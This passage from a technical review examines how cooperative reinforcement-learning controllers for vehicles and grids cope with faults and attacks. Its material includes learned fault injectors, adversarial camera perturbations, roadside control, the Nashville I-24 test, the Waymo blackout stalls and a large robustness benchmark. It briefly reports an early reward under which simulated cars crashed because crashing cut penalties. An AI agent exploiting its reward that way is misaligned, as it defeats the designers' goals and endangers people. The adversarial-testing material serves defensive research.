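where o is the true observation, b is the error and ε is the largest error allowed. A second learning agent, the fault injector, chooses b. It has access to all the cars' observations, and its reward is the negative of the sum of their rewards. It trains alongside the cars, so they face errors that become more harmful as they improve.

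Shi and colleagues argue that random errors are often too small to matter, which leaves the cars unprepared for the few that do. The injector tended to produce large errors. Its false positions were off by 9.1 metres on average, and the published mean square implies that most were off by about 7 to 11 metres.

The defence uses the fact that a car can't jump from one place to another between time steps. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, compares each neighbour's latest data with its earlier movement. It outputs a probability that the data are faulty and an estimate of the true position and speed. The driving policy receives the raw data and both outputs, so it can learn how far to rely on each. Training the recurrent network requires the true values, which only a simulator can supply in full.

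Over 1,000 runs, the network detected 95.8% of the faulty observations and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the rest. Its estimates cut the average position error from 9.1 to 3.4 metres and the average speed error from 3.5 to 1.5 metres per second. The remaining position error is still most of a car's length, which matters when the gaps between cars are small.

### How many collisions remain

In the main comparison, Shi and colleagues trained and tested all the methods with learned faults. Ordinary MADDPG had collisions in 22.9% of runs, the new method without its memory network in 15.1%, and the full method in 12.5%. They report no separate success rates, but if runs with collisions count as failures, the full method succeeded in at most 87.5% of runs.

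They describe this as close to fault-free performance, because ordinary MADDPG without any faults had collisions in 11.3% of runs. That comparison mixes two different controllers. It is more informative to follow one policy from good data to bad, which is possible with a further test of the best of six training runs for each method:

| Faults during the test | MADDPG | New method without memory | Full method |
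|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Random | 19.6% | 19.0% | 10.4% |
| From the injector trained with the full method | 18.5% | 14.6% | 6.8% |
| From an injector retrained against each finished policy | 21.6% | 15.2% | 10.1% |

The full method is clearly the best in every row, but it still has roughly three to four times as many collisions with faults as without them.

Random faults caused slightly more collisions for the full method than the retrained injector did. The injector is rewarded for any reduction in the cars' reward, whether from delays or crashes. Similarly, in the voltage control test, the attack that reduced reward the most caused fewer violations. An injector trained only to cause collisions would test safety better, and might well raise the collision figure above 10.1%.

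The collision rates are weak evidence of how often cars would crash on real motorways, because Shi and colleagues deliberately made the task hard, with varied starting speeds, tight gaps and cars that accelerate differently. Still, a controller that crashes in one of every 42 runs on perfect data needs a separate safeguard against collisions, and they suggest adding a safety check in future work.

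Errors that grow slowly are harder to catch. In one example, the position error grew by 1 metre and the speed error by 0.4 metres per second at each step. The network detected the fault at the fourth step, when the errors had reached 4 metres and 1.6 metres per second. At 0.1 metres per step, the position error would take 40 steps to reach 4 metres, more than twice the length of a run.

In these tests, each car's data about its own position and speed is always correct, and only one car at a time receives false data. A faulty satellite receiver would break both conditions, because it would give the car a wrong position, which the car would then broadcast to every car nearby. If all of them adjusted to the same false position, no car would have the correct data needed to work around the error.

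### Trust that depends on behaviour

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, address a different problem, which is that some drivers don't cooperate. They simulated a 10-kilometre, two-lane motorway with one ramp, where connected cars share the road with human-driven ones. Connected cars exchange data within 100 metres, ten times a second. Car i keeps a trust value $T_{ij}$ for each neighbour j, which starts at 0.5 and changes after each interaction:

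$$T_{ij}(t+1)=0.4\,T_{ij}(t)+0.6\,\delta$$

Here δ is 1 if the neighbour's latest action helped car i towards its goal and 0 if it didn't. Car i cooperates, for instance by yielding or opening a gap, when the trust value is 0.4 or more, and drives defensively otherwise. Trust also sets the share of car i's reward that comes from its neighbours' rewards. This share is zero up to a trust value of 0.4 and then rises steadily to one.

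With these settings, whether car i cooperates depends only on the neighbour's last action. One unhelpful action lowers a neighbour's trust value from 0.99 to 0.396, and one helpful action raises it from zero to 0.6. If the newest action had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.6, it would take nine unhelpful actions in a row to lower trust from 0.99 to below 0.4, but car i would also be slower to protect itself from a reckless driver.

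With 900 vehicles an hour, all of them connected, the collision rate was 2.5% for Trust-MARL and 5.2% for fixed rules. It was 4% for learning without cooperation and 3.2% for trust without learning. Average travel time fell from 780 seconds with fixed rules to 700 with Trust-MARL. Pan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes, but they label the resulting figures as reductions in their table and treat them as collision rates in their text, so the benefit of trust by itself remains unclear.

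The absolute collision rates are too high to be believable for real traffic. With only human-driven cars, the reported rate was 10.5% of merges. A fifth of the 900 vehicles use the ramp, so this would mean about 19 collisions an hour at a single slip road. Pan and colleagues also call these events conflicts, so they may be counting near misses. Either way, the rates are useful for little more than ranking the methods within this simulator.

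The tests varied the amount of traffic and the share of human drivers but included no sensor faults or false messages. Trust doesn't help much against those, because it measures whether a neighbour is helpful, not whether its data are true. A car that makes room for others while broadcasting a position ten metres off keeps its high trust value. Faulty data can also make car i lose trust in a helpful neighbour and stop cooperating with it, for example if the data wrongly show that neighbour closing a gap.

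### Estimating risk and training against altered images

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025) combine a learned estimate of risk with training against attack. They tested this method, R-CCMARL, on three cars crossing intersections, not merging, in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. Each car has a camera image and five numbers, including its speed and distance from the road centre, and shares features extracted from these with the other two.

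The risk estimate starts from pairs of cars. If both keep their present speed and direction, each will occupy the area where their paths cross for a certain interval. The risk is the time when both are in it, divided by the time from the first arrival to the last departure. Suppose one car would be there from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds from now and the other from 2.5 to 4.0. They overlap for 0.5 seconds out of 2.0, so the risk is 0.25. For a car that faces several others, the risks combine as

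$$P_{\text{tot}}=1-\prod_{i}(1-P_{\text{risk},i})$$

If a second car has a risk of 0.10, the total risk is 1 − 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.325. A neural network learns to predict how safe the coming steps will be, much as a critic predicts future reward. Training steers the policy away from actions that lead to danger later.

The attacker has full access to the policy's parameters and makes small changes to the camera image to push the car towards full throttle and the opposite steering. In training, Wang and colleagues calculate such an image at every step and penalise the policy for responding to it differently from the original. This makes the policy less sensitive to its camera, so, as with the voltage controllers, it may also respond more weakly to real changes.

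The experiment compared the method with MAPPO and with a version of the method that has the risk estimate but not the training against attacks. Each condition had 50 runs at a T-junction. The table gives the share of runs in which cars 1, 2 and 3 reached their goals.

| Images altered | MAPPO | Risk estimate only | R-CCMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 66%, 78% | 100%, 92%, 98% | 100%, 94%, 100% |
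| Car 2 only | 80%, 0%, 40% | 84%, 24%, 78% | 98%, 82%, 90% |
| All three | 40%, 0%, 0% | 78%, 8%, 70% | 90%, 78%, 84% |

When the attacker altered only car 2's images, car 3's success under MAPPO fell from 78% to 40%, although its own camera worked normally. Car 3 received false features from car 2 and also had to share the junction with it. The risk estimate helped all the cars in normal driving but gave car 2 almost no protection from the attack, so most of car 2's protection came from the training against attack.

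These success rates are for individual cars, so they overstate how often the whole team succeeded. Without an attack, all three R-CCMARL cars succeeded together in 94% of runs. The published figures imply that this share fell to between 52% and 78% when all the images were altered, depending on how often the cars' failures coincided. In a harder test, with seven other cars at a four-way junction, the three cars' success rates under attack were 56%, 58% and 42%, so the whole team succeeded at most 42% of the time. ERNIE, another robust training method, did worse, with 30%, 18% and 24%.

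The five numbers stayed correct in all these tests, and the attack was of the same type as in training. The tests therefore don't show how R-CCMARL would cope with a false speed, a lost radio link or a forged message that didn't start as an altered image. The merging study had false positions and speeds but no images, and a car on the road could have false measurements and altered images at once.

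### Letting the roadside drive

Cars that coordinate among themselves can perceive the same junction differently. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, avoid this by having a roadside unit make the decisions. The unit uses a laser scanner to monitor an intersection without traffic lights, calculates each connected car's throttle, braking and steering, and sends the commands by radio. It has separate policies for turning left, turning right and going straight. The policies first learn from recorded traffic at German intersections, then train together in CARLA with MAPPO.

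The test scene had five vehicles and up to three pedestrians, and the unit controlled one to three of the vehicles. The failure rate was 0.01% with one controlled car, 0.03% with two and 0.02% with three. Autoware, an open-source driving system that ran on a single car, failed in 5.31% of runs. The learned policies had an advantage over Autoware because they had trained at this intersection. But the three-car policy also failed in only 0.02% of runs on a map of a university campus where it had not trained, so its low failure rate was not specific to the training intersection.

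### How much 10,000 runs can prove

Yu and colleagues used 10,000 runs, so the three rates correspond to one, three and two failures. Suppose first that there had been none. If the true probability of failure is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

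The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ten thousand runs without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.03% per run. If 10,000 cars a day used the intersection, that rate would allow three failures a day. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million runs would take three million runs without a failure. R-CCMARL's cars 1 and 3 never failed in the 50 T-junction runs without an attack, so the bound there is about 6%.

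The roadside system had some failures, which raises the bounds. One failure in 10,000 runs gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.047%, two give 0.063% and three give 0.078%. The differences between one, two and three controlled cars could easily be chance, but the results don't show that coordinating three cars is as safe as driving one.

More runs reduce this uncertainty only for the conditions in the simulator. If the radio link dropped in one of every 1,000 real crossings and half of those crossings then failed, that alone would add 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate, which is more than any of the measured rates. These failures would not show up in a simulator without dropped links, however many runs were done. In these tests, a car that takes too long probably also counts as a failure, even if it doesn't crash.

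### From the simulator to a campus road

*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical test at the Institute of Science Tokyo. One small real car drove through a campus intersection while a simulated car approached from another direction. The roadside unit took control within 25 metres and treated both cars alike. Using a simulated car avoided the risk of a crash among pedestrians, but it meant the test never had two real cars depending on each other.

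The comparison system received the same information from the roadside unit, but the car's own Autoware software controlled the driving. When a pedestrian stepped out of a blind spot, the car under roadside control stopped 8.5 metres away on average, compared with 3.2 metres for Autoware. It also waited less and got through the intersection in 12.1 seconds instead of 15.2. These averages are encouraging, but they come from an unstated number of trials and are far too little evidence to estimate how often the system would fail.

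Unlike the 2025 simulations, the physical test measured the delays. Perception took about 29 milliseconds, transmission 8.5, the decision 42 and the car's mechanical response 100. The total is roughly 180 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 kilometres an hour travels 1.5 metres. Yu and colleagues also simulated three real Japanese intersections with 20 vehicles each, and their system had fewer conflicts than both alternatives. Their simulations included a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds, which covers only transmission and the decision. A fixed delay also leaves out occasional long delays, which are more likely to cause trouble.

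### If the roadside unit fails

In the 2026 design, Autoware drives until the handover is complete and again after the car has left the intersection. Yu and colleagues report no test in which the unit fails between those two points. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car covers the 25 metres to the centre in three seconds. In that time it would have to detect that the commands had stopped, switch to its own software and plan its movements, while every other controlled car did the same without coordination.

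The Autoware results don't show what would happen if the roadside unit failed completely, because Autoware still had the unit's view of the blind spot. Without that view, the car may not detect the pedestrian until it is too close to stop. It would be safer for the unit to send each car a short plan that ends in a stop before the paths cross, and to extend the plan only while the connection works.

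A unit that keeps sending wrong commands would be worse. If someone knocked its laser scanner two degrees out of line, a pedestrian 25 metres away would appear almost a metre from their true position, and every car would act on the same error. The cars could check the commands against their own sensors, but not in the blind spots that the unit is there to cover.

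## Automated cars on public roads: a 100-car experiment and a stalled fleet

The campus test in Tokyo involved one real car. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a research group led by US universities, put 100 cars with experimental speed controllers into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Some of the controllers had been trained by reinforcement learning. Three years later, hundreds of driverless taxis were operating in San Francisco when a power cut turned off the traffic lights. The learned controllers in Nashville were trained without teammates, and the taxis are not known to use cooperative MARL. But both cases involved many copies of the same software on public roads, as a deployed team of learned agents probably would.

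### Damping a traffic wave

When one driver on a crowded motorway brakes a little, the driver behind brakes harder, and cars further back stop for no visible reason. This stop-and-go wave wastes fuel because every car brakes and then accelerates again. A car that leaves a larger gap and keeps a steady speed can absorb part of the wave for the cars behind it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment on a circular road, in which a single car following a hand-written rule reduced the variance in speed by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%.

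A motorway is harder, since other drivers can move into the gap. The automated cars were also rare there, with an expected share of 1% to 3% of traffic according to *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), so each had 30 to 100 human-driven cars around it. Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California* reports that the fleet drove in the morning rush hour from 14 to 18 November. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the cars as ordinary Nissan, Cadillac and Toyota models. The added equipment controlled only the speed, and a driver steered.

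### One agent in training, many copies on the road

Jang and colleagues trained their controller with PPO, the algorithm used to train the more robust of the two microgrid teams, but with only one learning agent. In the simulator, a lead car repeats the recorded speeds of a real drive on Interstate 24. The learning car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the learning car. The researchers then installed copies of the trained policy in the real cars.

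The reward took several attempts. The first version consisted only of penalties, for fuel and for acceleration, and the simulated cars crashed. A crash ended the run, and a short run collected fewer penalties. Crashes stopped in the third version, which counted the fuel of the whole column and looked further ahead. The final reward at each step was

$$r_t=1-c_1a_t^2-c_2\,(v_t-v_t^{\text{sp}})^2-\frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_t^i-c_4P_t$$

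Here $a_t$ is the car's acceleration, $v_t$ its speed and $v_t^{\text{sp}}$ the speed that a central planner recommends. $E_t^i$ is the fuel that vehicle i burns. The sum covers the learning car and the human-driven cars behind it, so the agent gains by making their journey smoother. $P_t$ is 1 if the gap to the car ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty on large gaps, the agent would save the most fuel by stopping on the motorway.

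The deployed controller combines two learned policies, one for speeds below 60 miles per hour and one for higher speeds. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the low-speed policy by itself cut fuel use by 25% to 29%, but only by driving 28% to 34% more slowly.

### Limits around the learned controller

An earlier design let the policy choose the acceleration directly. A safety rule overrode it and braked at 3 metres per second squared whenever the gap h to the car ahead was too small:

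$$h\le 6\left[v\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)+1-v_{\text{lead}}\right]$$

Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second. The rule deliberately overstates the car's own speed, then brakes if the car would reach the one ahead within six seconds at that speed. Two cars both travelling at 30 metres per second must therefore stay more than 30 metres apart. Without the overstatement, the rule would require no gap between them, because cars at the same speed never meet. The policy also lost reward each time the rule intervened, to discourage it from relying on the rule.

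The deployed version can only adjust the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed unless it has to slow down for a vehicle ahead. The policy outputs a speed setting and one of three gap settings, roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the smallest gap is about 36 metres. If the cruise control works, a fault in the neural network can't bring the car closer to the one ahead than a driver could by choosing the same settings.

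The policy's inputs are the car's speed, its recent accelerations, the current settings, the planner's advice and whether there is a vehicle within about 80 metres, but not the distance to that vehicle. Some of the cars didn't make their radar data available to the researchers, so a policy that didn't need the distance could run on many more of them. According to Jang and colleagues, this let the researchers control nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

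These limits mainly protect against hitting the car ahead. Cruise control prevents such a collision, but it also obeys a speed setting that is far too low, and a car that slows to 30 miles per hour in fast traffic endangers the cars behind it. The driver was probably the most important safeguard against that.

### Late data and central advice

A single car has no information about a queue two kilometres away, so the consortium ran a Speed Planner on a central server, which sent recommended speeds to the cars over the mobile network. Each car in the fleet sent a report every second, and the planner combined these reports with a commercial feed of average speeds for road segments about half a mile long. The feed was usually about three minutes late, though Lee and colleagues cite delays of three to five minutes, and in some cases up to ten.

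A wave moving backwards at 15 kilometres an hour travels 750 metres in three minutes, about the length of a segment, and 2.5 kilometres in ten. Advice based on the raw feed would slow cars down where the wave used to be. The planner therefore estimated current traffic from the old data and the fleet's own reports, and the cars' controllers could also account for the age of the advice.

One of the alternative controllers gives a rough idea of how much energy the cars would save without advice. The researchers trained it to imitate a controller that used live traffic data, but gave it only what a car can measure itself. Over ten simulated scenarios, it saved 14.5% of the energy, compared with 16.6% for the controller it imitated. It kept most of the savings, but it was trained to work without live data and never ran in the November test. A policy that always received advice in training could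 do worse when the connection drops. The cruise control would still keep the car's distance, because it doesn't depend on the mobile network.

Wrong speed advice would be more dangerous than no advice, because the reward penalises any difference between the car's speed and the recommended speed. A planner that recommended 30 miles per hour on a clear road could slow every car in the fleet at once.

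### Simulated savings and one wave on the road

The simulations that guided the choice of controller assumed that 4% of cars were automated. The table shows how traffic changed under the deployed combination compared with human driving only. The changes are calculated from the published averages for two versions of the planner.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel used per mile | Traffic flow | Average speed |
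|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | −2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Stop-and-go wave | −17.5% to −23.0% | +1.7% to +2.7% | −2.1% to −2.3% |
| Free flow | 0.0% to +0.2% | +1.5% to +1.6% | +0.3% to +0.4% |

Fuel savings were large only when there was a traffic wave to remove. The learned controller saved more fuel than a rival without reinforcement learning in the wave, where the rival saved up to 15%, but less in the bottleneck, where the rival saved up to 5%. These figures are based on two recorded drives and a single lane of traffic, and have no error ranges. The share of automated cars was also higher than the consortium expected on the road.

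Road measurements are harder to interpret because nobody can repeat the same rush hour without the automated cars. A wave that shrinks behind one of them might have shrunk anyway. It helps that the test took place on a four-mile stretch where a system recorded every vehicle's path, so researchers can follow a wave from car to car. Using these records, *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* presents evidence that a single automated car dissipated a stop-and-go wave in open traffic. The car had a hand-written controller, so the result supports the idea of smoothing traffic with a few cars more than it supports the use of learned controllers.

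The mixture of controllers also makes it hard to credit any one of them. The later journal version, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), explains that the system could combine different planners, controllers and sensors, and that the team tried most combinations before the test.

### Cooperation left out

In an earlier simulation of a Californian motorway with 10% automated cars, the consortium's researchers used multi-agent reinforcement learning to train a controller that cut average fuel use by 25%. For Nashville, they used single-agent training and a hand-designed central planner, and the cars did not exchange messages. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes the Interstate 24 controller, calls the design of such controllers an open question, partly because traffic involves many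 agents and no car observes all of it.

This gave up some possible benefits. For example, two automated cars side by side could agree to slow down together, giving other drivers less reason to change lanes into the gap. The Nashville cars could arrange this only through the planner's general advice. But no car had learned to rely on what another would do, so if ten cars had dropped out, the other 90 would have been in much the same position as in training, unlike the inverters or StarCraft units that lose a teammate.

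Cooperative learning has been used on public roads in at least one other way. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes agents that set motorway speed limits, while human drivers still decide how to respond.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had more than 800 driverless taxis in the area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car may also send staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains.

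Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many of them sent confirmation requests at around the same time, which created a backlog. Cars waiting for a response added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

City records contain details that Waymo's account omits. They are reported here second-hand from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by *Fast Company* magazine. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up firefighters on their way to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent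 nearly three hours on the phone with the company.

Accounts differ on why the service stopped. Waymo writes that it paused the service as officials urged residents to stay off the streets. According to GSMinfo, the mayor first had trouble reaching the company and then demanded the pause. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in groups, and resumed service the next day.

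### Why the requests came together

Suppose each of N cars needs help at a given moment with probability p. The variance in the number that need help at once is

$$\mathrm{Var}=Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

where ρ is the correlation between any two cars. With 800 cars and a probability of 1%, about eight need help on average. If the cars are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is 2.8, so staff for 20 simultaneous requests would almost always be enough. A correlation of only 0.05 raises the standard deviation to 18.

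Identical software increases this correlation. When one human driver hesitates at a dark signal, others may go ahead, but copies of one controller will tend to hesitate in the same situations. Cooperative MARL often produces copies too, because agents can share a single neural network in training. The correlation also weakens the evidence from testing. Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of autonomous driving, which include many separate encounters with pedestrians and cyclists but very few city-wide blackouts. Because cars with the same software tend to behave alike, 800 of them in one blackout are closer to one observation than to 800.

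Invented numbers can illustrate the backlog. Suppose staff can answer 600 requests an hour, and each of 800 cars normally sends one every four hours, for a total of 200 an hour. In a blackout, each moving car sends 2.4 requests an hour, for instance because it reaches a dark signal every five minutes and needs help at one in five. If the blackout affects only a tenth of the cars, the total is 372 requests an hour and waits are short. If it affects all of them, the total would be 1,920 if they all kept moving. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue settles once only 250 cars are moving, since 250 × 2.4 = 600. The other 550 are stuck, waiting an average of 55 minutes for an answer.

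Doubling the staff would still leave 300 cars stuck. If the cars sent requests at one in 20 dark traffic signals instead of one in five, there would be 480 requests an hour, and the original staff could handle them all.

Waymo's main remedy resembles the second option. It announced a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and it says they worked in smaller outages. Fewer requests should reduce delays, but people will then check fewer crossings, so the cars' own decisions have to be correct more often.

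Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. California's Department of Motor Vehicles was drafting rules for remote drivers at the time.

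### Fleet stoppages in 2026

Waymo has grown quickly since then. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the company was operating in 15 US cities and that its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared for.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy San Francisco traffic after a fireworks display, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. No signals had failed this time, so the update for power cuts would have helped little. The cars again shared a weakness, because a traffic jam that drains one car's battery also drains those of the cars around it.

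Waymo paused its Bay Area service again on 18 November 2026 because of flooding. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, which describes only two disabled or blocking cars. Taking cars off the road early limits how many can fail together, whatever the cause, but it requires advance warning, which isn't available for an earthquake or a substation fire.

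San Francisco now uses virtual boundaries to keep the cars away from large events, according to GSMinfo, and the mayor supports state and national standards for how the cars behave in emergencies.

### When the safe response is to stop

Stopping and asking for help is usually sensible for a single car that can't interpret a junction, but hundreds of cars doing so can block ambulances. Something similar happened in the Iberian blackout, when plants disconnected to protect their own equipment. A fallback therefore needs testing with the whole fleet using it at once.

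In Nashville, every car had its own driver who could take over, so each added car came with its own human help. Waymo's cars share a much smaller remote staff and need a connection to reach it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. In its account, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention the networks. If some cars also lost their connection, more staff would not have helped them.

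Some robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Cooperative control could work out which cars to move first if the cars could exchange messages without the mobile network.

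## A comparison across 82,620 experiments

The teams of agents described so far had different tasks, disturbances and measures of success. If one microgrid team copes with false data and another becomes unstable, the reason could be the algorithm, the network, the attack or some detail of the training. To separate these causes, researchers have to test many teams under the same disturbances. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They attacked teams through their observations, actions and rewards, and found many leading algorithms vulnerable to all three kinds of attack, but they tested them only in StarCraft battles. Li and colleagues have since made a far larger comparison, which includes voltage control and traffic.

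### Three algorithms and 18 tasks

The comparison covers MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that gives every agent its own network. The tasks come from four simulated environments:

| Environment | Tasks | Steps per run | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | about 80 | Two hands push, stack, throw or catch objects |
| Drones | 6 | about 1,600 | Small drones fly to their targets without colliding |
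| Traffic | 3 | about 1,000 | Traffic lights set their timing, or cars follow a leader |
| Voltage | 3 | about 200 | Solar inverters keep a network's voltage within limits |

Li and colleagues also varied 15 hyperparameters, the settings that an engineer chooses before training, such as the size of the neural network. They changed one setting at a time, which gave 34 versions, and trained each version with five random seeds (repeats that differ only in their random numbers). Each team then went through 27 evaluations: one undisturbed, 13 during a disturbance and 13 after it had ended. The total is

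$$5\times18\times34\times27=82{,}620$$

The work took about 230,000 hours on graphics cards, or 26 years on a single card. By this count there were 3,060 trained teams with 27 tests each, so the study has far fewer independent results than the headline number suggests. (The product has no factor for the three algorithms, so the true number of teams may be higher.)

### Thirteen disturbances

The experiments use thirteen disturbances. Six affect observations, six affect actions, and one changes the simulator itself, for example the mass of an object or the demand for electricity. The observation and action disturbances come in three strengths. Random ones are noise or random actions, greedy ones do as much immediate harm as possible, and learned ones come from an attacker trained to reduce the team's reward over the whole run. Each strength affects either all agents with a budget of 0.1 or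 a single agent with a budget of 0.2.

For observations, the budget ε limits the size of the error. For actions, it sets how often the disturbance takes over:

$$\pi'=\epsilon\,\hat\pi+(1-\epsilon)\,\pi$$

Here π is the agent's own policy and $\hat\pi$ is the disturbing policy. At ε = 0.1, each agent takes a disturbed action about once in ten steps.

The difference between the two budgets depends on the number of agents. In a network with 38 inverters, disturbing each agent with probability 0.1 produces 3.8 disturbed actions per step on average, 19 times as many as disturbing one agent with probability 0.2. With two robot hands, the averages are equal. For the learned attack on a single agent's actions, the appendix gives a probability of 1, but the main text gives 0.2. A probability of 1 gives the attacker complete control of the agent, which is what "compromised" usually means, whereas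 an agent attacked with probability 0.2 still follows its own policy most of the time.

None of the 13 disturbances affects messages, although the traffic agents exchange them with their neighbours. The comparison therefore can't show how teams cope with a lost radio link or a forged report.

### When good performance predicts robustness

Teams that performed well undisturbed also tended to perform well under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. For each disturbance, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between the undisturbed and disturbed scores, which is 1 if the two always rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. This correlation fell steadily as the loss of performance caused by the disturbance grew. A separate coefficient, which measures how regular that decline was, was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience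 (both p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a pattern less than once in 1,000 times).

Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. A disturbance too weak to change anything leaves every team with its undisturbed score, so the correlation is 1 however good or bad the controllers are. The advice to prepare for mild disturbances by improving ordinary performance is therefore sound but not very informative. The result for severe disturbances is more useful. If team A scores 100 undisturbed and team B scores 90, A stays ahead when a disturbance lowers each score by 1 to 3 points. When each score can fall by anywhere from 10 to 70 points, the undisturbed scores are little help in predicting which team will do better.

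Two simulated drone tasks showed the difference between robustness and resilience. In one, slightly false observations made two drones drift around their targets, but they flew normally once the false observations stopped. In the other, two drones coped with extra obstacles with only minor collisions, but flew badly when a run started from where the disturbance had left them, close to the target. One accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back.

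### Robustness to one disturbance is weak evidence about another

Li and colleagues also found that teams that did well under one observation disturbance tended to do well under the others, and the same was true for action disturbances. Correlations across the three types of disturbance (observation, action and environment) were significantly lower (p < 0.001 for both robustness and resilience). Correlations also differed significantly between disturbances that affect all agents and those that affect one (p < 0.05).

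Inverters that tolerate noisy voltage readings may therefore fail when one of them sticks, and tolerating small errors in every agent may not protect a team from large errors in one. The adversarially trained voltage controller and the self-driving cars of R-CCMARL were tested against the same type of attack they were trained on, so their good results are weak evidence of robustness to other types.

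The tests show that correlations between different kinds of disturbance are lower, but not that they are zero, so "uncorrelated" in the paper's headings is too strong. The tests may also overstate the evidence. Thirteen disturbances form 78 distinct pairs, but the test that compares the three kinds has 156 data points, possibly because each pair was counted twice. If so, counting each pair once would probably leave the difference between kinds significant, but not the difference between one agent and all agents.

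No algorithm was significantly more robust overall. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute MADDPG's result to the random noise it adds to the agents' actions throughout training, so that the team learns to handle actions that differ from the intended ones. MAPPO and HAPPO also explore at first, but their policies become more predictable as training goes on.

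Their explanation for why MAPPO and HAPPO handle disturbed observations better is less convincing. They credit the centralised critic, but MADDPG has one too, and the critic is not used after training. Something else about the algorithms must account for the difference.

### Settings that matter as much as the algorithm

In 9 of the 18 tasks, the choice of settings affected performance more than the choice of algorithm. Seven choices had a clear average effect across the tasks, all with p < 0.001:

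| Setting | What it does | Better choice on average | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Decides which saved version of a team to keep | The best-scoring version, not the last | 6.16 |
| Critic's learning rate | Sets how fast the critic changes | Faster than the policy | 10.02 |
| Activation function | Shapes how each artificial neuron responds | Leaky ReLU, which never switches a neuron off completely | 6.31 |
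| Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) | Blends short- and long-term estimates of how good an action was | Off | 7.44 |
| PopArt | Rescales the values that the critic learns to predict | Off | 4.84 |
| Parameter sharing | Gives all agents one network | Off | 7.01 |
| Exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO | Rewards the agents for varying their actions | More | 6.64 |

The t value compares the average difference with its variation between cases, so a larger value is stronger evidence that the effect is real, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. The tests for settings that apply to all the algorithms have 162 pairs, which equals 18 tasks × 3 algorithms × 3 measures (undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience). If Li and colleagues counted this way, the t values are somewhat too high, because the three measures come from the same teams and the pairs therefore aren't independent.

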